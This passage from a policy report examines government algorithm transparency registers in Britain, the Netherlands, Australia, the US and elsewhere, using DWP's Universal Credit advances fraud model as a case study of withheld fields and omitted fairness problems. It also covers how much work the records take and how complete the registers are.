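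The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. Officials imagine that someone has requested the complete record, and leave out whatever they could lawfully refuse to release. Normally they give less detail or mark a field as exempt, with a reason. They may withhold the whole record only if they could not confirm that the tool exists. The policy warns against using commercial secrecy too freely and recommends that departments make the duty to publish clear to suppliers when inviting tenders. The guidance calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and argues that if the general facts in a record put a tool at risk, the tool very likely has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. Spain's Supreme Court reasoned similarly about BOSCO.

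The government has also linked the standard to its control of digital spending. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), departments that want approval for high-risk projects must explain how they will meet the duty, but they do not automatically lose the money if they say they will not meet it.

### From nine records to 125

At the end of 2024, three years after its launch, the register held only nine records. The Government Digital Service counted 59 in early May 2025, and there were 125 by April 2026, according to *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026, Civil Service World). Voluntary publication had produced very few records, and most of the growth came after departments were required to publish.

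The government had promised that by the end of 2025 departments would publish records for all the tools they had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that they did. The promise did not cover arm's-length bodies or newer tools, and it relied on the departments' own searches.

Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent project that collected every record, found 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. It found six from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), whereas Trendall counted 12, so even outsiders who set out to count the records can reach different totals.

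In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the government keeps a register of AI systems across its departments. The minister Ian Murray pointed to the standard in reply, as Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records. This only partly answered the question, because departments need not register tools for internal work.

### The record of a fraud model

New claimants of Universal Credit, a DWP benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. Since 2021 a machine-learning model has estimated how likely each request is to be fraudulent, and an employee decides on the requests it flags as high-risk. DWP published the public record for the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on 16 December 2025, more than four years after the model went into use.

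DWP withheld its answers to 17 of the form's 51 fields, saying they could help people commit fraud. The withheld fields include eight of the nine on the data behind the model, the number of requests it handles, and its technical name and version number. It is hard to see how a version number would help a fraudster. A claimant or auditor needs it to know which model a document refers to, as the organisations suing the French benefits agency discovered.

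Three of the most useful answers are incomplete, and other DWP documents fill some of the gaps.

| | In the record | In other DWP documents |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | About three times better than random selection at finding fraud | About 7,000 rejected requests and less than £5 million saved in three years |
| Limits | "Minimal concerns" about discrimination | Less effective than expected for some age groups and for non-UK nationals, so DWP will retrain the model |
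| Alternatives | Other fraud controls, which complement the model | Doing nothing, or checking every applicant's evidence |

Readers cannot interpret "three times better" without knowing how often random selection finds fraud, but the record contains enough for a rough estimate. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million, or 7.5%. If the share of fraudulent requests is similar, random checks would find fraud in at most 7 or 8 requests out of 100, and the model in at most 22 or 23. At least three-quarters of the people the model flags would then be honest. According to the record, if staff approve a flagged request, the median delay is one day longer than for requests approved automatically.

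DWP also writes that the model helped cut the estimated scale of fraud by more than half. But Trendall quotes a letter to MPs in which the department's most senior official put the model's direct savings below £5 million over three years and credited other controls with preventing considerably more. The department did not answer when a sister publication of Trendall's outlet asked whether the model had saved more than it cost.

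DWP had described the model's limits five months earlier in a separate document, *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment* (2025). For each group, analysts compared how often the model flagged requests with how often staff then rejected the flagged requests. Both rates were higher for claimants under 35 than for the comparison group, aged 35 to 44. Some other age groups were more likely to have a request flagged but less likely to have it rejected, and DWP concluded that "the model is not working as effectively as we would expect". The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected the flagged requests of both groups at the same rate.

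Suppose, with invented figures, that the model flags 2% of requests from UK nationals and 4% from people of other nationalities, and that staff reject a tenth of the flagged requests in each group. Out of 10,000 requests from each group, 180 honest UK nationals and 360 honest people of other nationalities would face an extra check. Of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, DWP measured only age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others.

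The record links to this assessment but repeats only its favourable conclusion. DWP entered the same sentence about "minimal concerns" under risks, where the guidance says departments should list possible harms and the steps taken against them. A reader has to open the assessment, a much longer document, to learn that DWP itself had found problems.

A claimant whose request DWP refuses can appeal in the normal way, but cannot learn whether the model flagged her. The employee who refuses her doesn't know either, because DWP mixes randomly chosen requests with the flagged ones and does not reveal which are which. This is a sensible protection against automation bias, but it also means the employee could not explain the model's part in her case even if the claimant asked.

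Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people cannot complain about an unjustified exemption in the register, as they can under the Freedom of Information Act, so departments risk "marking their own homework". People could presumably request withheld information under the Act and complain if refused, but that takes much longer than checking the register.

Watchdogs can also check withheld information by inspecting it privately. In August 2026 the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported that DWP had shown it classified material, including during a visit. The material satisfied the IMA that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The public cannot verify this finding, and it does not explain why the model flagged more foreign nationals. A model can do so without using nationality if other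 facts it uses, such as how long someone has lived at an address, differ between foreign and British nationals.

### The evaluation of public trust

In its list of progress on digital reforms, the Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. It says it analysed published records and gained insights for future reporting, but the entry gives no results. Analysing the records can show whether they are clear, but to find out whether they increase trust, the evaluators would also have had to ask people who had read them.

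Trust is also a doubtful goal for a register. A reader who trusted the fraud model more after reading its record would have been relying on an incomplete account. Including the model's problems with older claimants and foreign nationals might have justifiably reduced trust. It would be better to judge a register by whether readers can find out what a tool does badly.

### The Dutch register

The Netherlands launched a national algorithm register in December 2022. Its publication standard, described in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), has four categories: general information, responsible use, functioning, and metadata. Officials must state whether a system is self-learning. The standard has no separate field for training data and none for attaching technical documentation.

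Peljto and colleagues regard the standard as voluntary. They cite a study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. A town with no entries may therefore still use algorithms.

A register entry for AERIUS, the nitrogen model, would add little to what the government already publishes about it. Officials could describe in general terms what the software calculates and from which data, but objectors already know that. Objectors have argued about the safety margins and the distance at which the results become unreliable, which officials would have to describe in free text, if they included them at all.

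de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined the register of one Dutch city, which lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones and labels each as high or low risk. They chose Avola, a rule-based system that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. A register limited to AI in the sense of the EU's AI Act might well have left it out. The entry is fairly full. It covers the data, the legal provisions, the caseworker's discretion and the complaints procedure, and it mentions assessments of privacy and fundamental rights.

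The study's eight participants were city staff, municipal ombudsmen and members of civil society organisations. Together they mapped how the system works in practice and who supervises it. Their contributions helped the researchers identify hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone, including wrongful refusals of benefit, a gradual decline in the system's performance and people's inability to contest mistakes. With eight participants in one city, the study cannot show how common these problems are, but it suggests that even a good description of a system may not reveal how it could fail.

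### Australia's transparency statements

Since February 2025, Australia has required most federal departments and agencies to publish a single AI transparency statement, rather than a record for each tool. Defence and intelligence bodies are exempt. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, began looking for the statements in August 2025 and found no public list of them or of the agencies that had to publish them. Agencies must, however, email a link to their statement to the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy.

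The researchers wrote a program that searched government websites, then went through the sites of individual agencies. They collected 110 statements. They found none for 30 other bodies that the policy may cover, whereas the Digital Transformation Agency counted 92 agencies as bound by the policy and compliant. The statements also varied in quality:

- 19 repeated or paraphrased the official standard without giving concrete information.
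- 14 did not mention human oversight, and half of these came from agencies that use AI.
- 11 did not say whether the agency had appointed an accountable official, and eight of these came from agencies that use AI.
- Five left it unclear whether the agency uses AI at all.

An agency that copies the standard can formally comply with the policy while telling the public nothing. Agencies face no penalty for publishing a poor statement or none, and the researchers doubt that courts would enforce a mere policy. They recommend that the Digital Transformation Agency publish links to all the statements in one place, and that agencies state separately whether the public interacts with their AI, whether it significantly affects people and whether it makes decisions without human involvement. A statement about AI would probably still have omitted the averaging behind Robodebt, because it was simple arithmetic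 and not AI.

### The changing US inventories

The United States requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI, under an executive order and an Act of Congress. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared three releases. (Dipto Das also led the study of Canada's register.)

| Release | Entries | Fields | Entries matched in the next release |
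|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | 254 (36%) |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | 1,332 (62%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | – |

The inventory has no permanent identifiers, so someone who read about a tool in 2024 cannot rely on finding it again a year later. The 2024 file had no identifiers of any kind, and 704 entries lacked one in 2025. The researchers first linked entries with the same identifier or nearly the same title. A program then proposed pairs with similar names and descriptions, and one researcher accepted or rejected the most likely ones. They could follow only 150 uses through all three releases. The others may be new or discontinued, or agencies may have renamed, split or merged them.

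In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the uses that researchers could trace as affecting people's rights or safety. The government then replaced those two labels with a single category, "high-impact", which covers the same kinds of effects. Agencies left 44 of the 272 uses out of the new category, so they no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or ways to appeal for them. Agencies may have misclassified some of the 44 in 2024, but readers cannot tell because most entries contained no explanation or only a template sentence.

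Agencies left fewer required answers blank over time. But Das and colleagues found that, on four questions that were compulsory for the same uses in both 2024 and 2025, one agency supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. Whether an entry improved depended more on which agency filled it in than on the system it described. Agencies reported established training for operating staff for fewer than one in five high-impact uses.

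### Facts that registers rarely give

Das and Guha (2026) collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries for *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* and reduced the registers' forms to 23 comparable fields. The same system can appear in several sources, so the records do not measure how much AI each country uses.

Most registers have a common core of descriptive facts, but they seldom have fields for appeals, risks, legal basis or outside evaluation, which someone contesting a decision would need most. Das and Guha distinguish a field missing from the form from one that officials left blank, and found that forms with more fields often had many blanks. Where a national and an international register covered the same country, their lists of systems only partly overlapped.

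Germany has no national register, but at least five separate initiatives publish information on AI systems. Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of Lorenz's proposal for a national register into a checklist and applied it to the two main platforms. They found gaps in several areas, above all in training data documentation and risk assessments. Lorenz had already noticed that the same application could appear on several platforms under different names.

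The British form covers most of what these researchers found missing, since it has fields for appeals, risks, performance and assessments. But the fraud model's record shows that an official can fill in a field without answering the question. A rule that Peljto and colleagues report from a survey of 34 registers in the EU could help. Under this rule, officials should justify every gap instead of leaving the field empty.

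It's not clear that ordinary citizens read registers. Rotterdam's auditors could not tell whom their city's register was meant to inform. Nieuwenhuizen found that even Dutch oversight bodies and campaigners thought the entries were of limited use, and recommended writing for these groups because they can act on what they read. This advice fits the British case, where campaigners and a journalist pressed for the fraud model's record and then compared it with other documents.

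Registration also benefits officials. According to Nieuwenhuizen, it makes civil servants consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. She calls it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Registration could have this effect even if the record were never published, and the British guidance recommends completing a record for a tool that must stay secret.

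### How much work a record takes

According to the official guidance, most British teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. At that rate, the 125 records published by April 2026 took between 375 and 625 hours to write, less than five months' work for one official. Writing the 3,611 US entries at the same rate would take about 7 to 11 people working for a year, though the American form is shorter.

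These figures leave out finding the tools, questioning suppliers, getting approvals and answering the central team's comments. Those tasks probably take more time than the writing, and they help explain why so few records existed before 2025. The Government Digital Service revised the form in May 2025 so that teams would spend less time redrafting. That July it began offering public bodies tailored sessions on identifying their tools and writing the records.

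Sensitive tools also need a security review. Someone has to decide for each field whether an exemption applies, and the guidance recommends discussing technical details with specialists and suppliers. Selman suggested to Trendall that public bodies should work out what they can publish while they are still developing a tool, so that it doesn't take two years of outside scrutiny to settle the question. The British guidance similarly recommends starting the record during design, when a department can still write the disclosure into the supplier's contract.

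Keeping records up to date can take about as many hours each year as it took to write them. The guidance recommends reviewing each record every few months. If a review takes an hour and happens four times a year, 125 records need 500 hours annually. Authorities may be tempted to promise less. In December 2025 an Australian agency dropped its pledge to update its transparency statement at least once a year, according to APS AI Tracker's *Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority*. The tracker, a website, uses an AI model to compare successive versions of such statements, so outsiders can now follow changes with little effort even if agencies do not announce them.

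Updates can also make a statement much better. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* reports that the Australian department responsible for benefits policy rewrote its statement in early 2026. The new version names the AI tools staff use and lists the department's duties under the government's AI policy, most of them marked "in development".

### Reusing existing assessments

Departments often have to document the same system several times, for instance in a data protection assessment, an equality assessment, a request for funding and a public record. Reusing these documents should save time. Under the British guidance, a team that links to a complete public assessment does not have to summarise it.

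DWP took much of the fraud model's record almost word for word from the fairness assessment, so writing it cannot have taken long. However, it copied the passages about safeguards and savings and left out the finding that the model worked less well than expected. A link makes the whole document available, but few people follow it if the summary suggests that nothing is wrong. Requiring anyone who reuses an assessment to copy its main criticisms as well would reduce this problem with little extra work.

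Reuse saves work only if the earlier document contains the information the form requires. Fourteen of the 51 fields in the British form concern data, and a data protection assessment probably covers most of them. It is less likely to contain the model's error rate or the alternatives that the team rejected. Officials without a suitable document may copy text without the required information, as the Australian agencies did when they paraphrased the standard. An unpublished assessment also needs its own security review before anyone can link to it.

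### Complete lists or fuller records

People can draw conclusions from a tool's absence from a register only if the register is complete. Authorities that choose which tools to list may list only the harmless ones. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in 2020. Critics cited by Peljto and colleagues objected that these registers covered mostly uncontroversial tools and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

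A complete list of brief entries gives people little they can use to dispute a decision. In the US inventory, the few hundred uses that affect rights or safety are listed among thousands of others. A department that has to describe every translation tool also has less staff time to explain the system that flags claimants.

Suppose a department has 100 tools, ten of which influence decisions about individuals. Full records for all 100, at five hours each, would take 500 hours. A half-hour entry for every tool, plus full records for those ten, would take 100 hours. Using the same 100 hours only for full records would cover 20 tools and leave 80 unlisted. Writing a short entry for every tool and full records for a few therefore seems the best use of the time. This resembles the US system, in which agencies must answer more questions about high-impact uses.

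Such a system depends on who decides which ten tools matter. Agencies have a reason to choose the category with less paperwork, and 44 American uses lost their status without a proper explanation. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, dated versions and a reason for every change of category. These would add a sentence or two to an entry and let readers see when an agency had removed a tool from scrutiny.

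The US inventory also lists each use of AI separately, a practice that would be valuable for simulation models if registers included them. Officials who gave a model a new purpose, as Dutch officials did with AERIUS after 2019 and British officials did with the model behind the rail loans, would have to write a new entry. If the form had a field for validation, they would also have to state their evidence that the model suited the new purpose.
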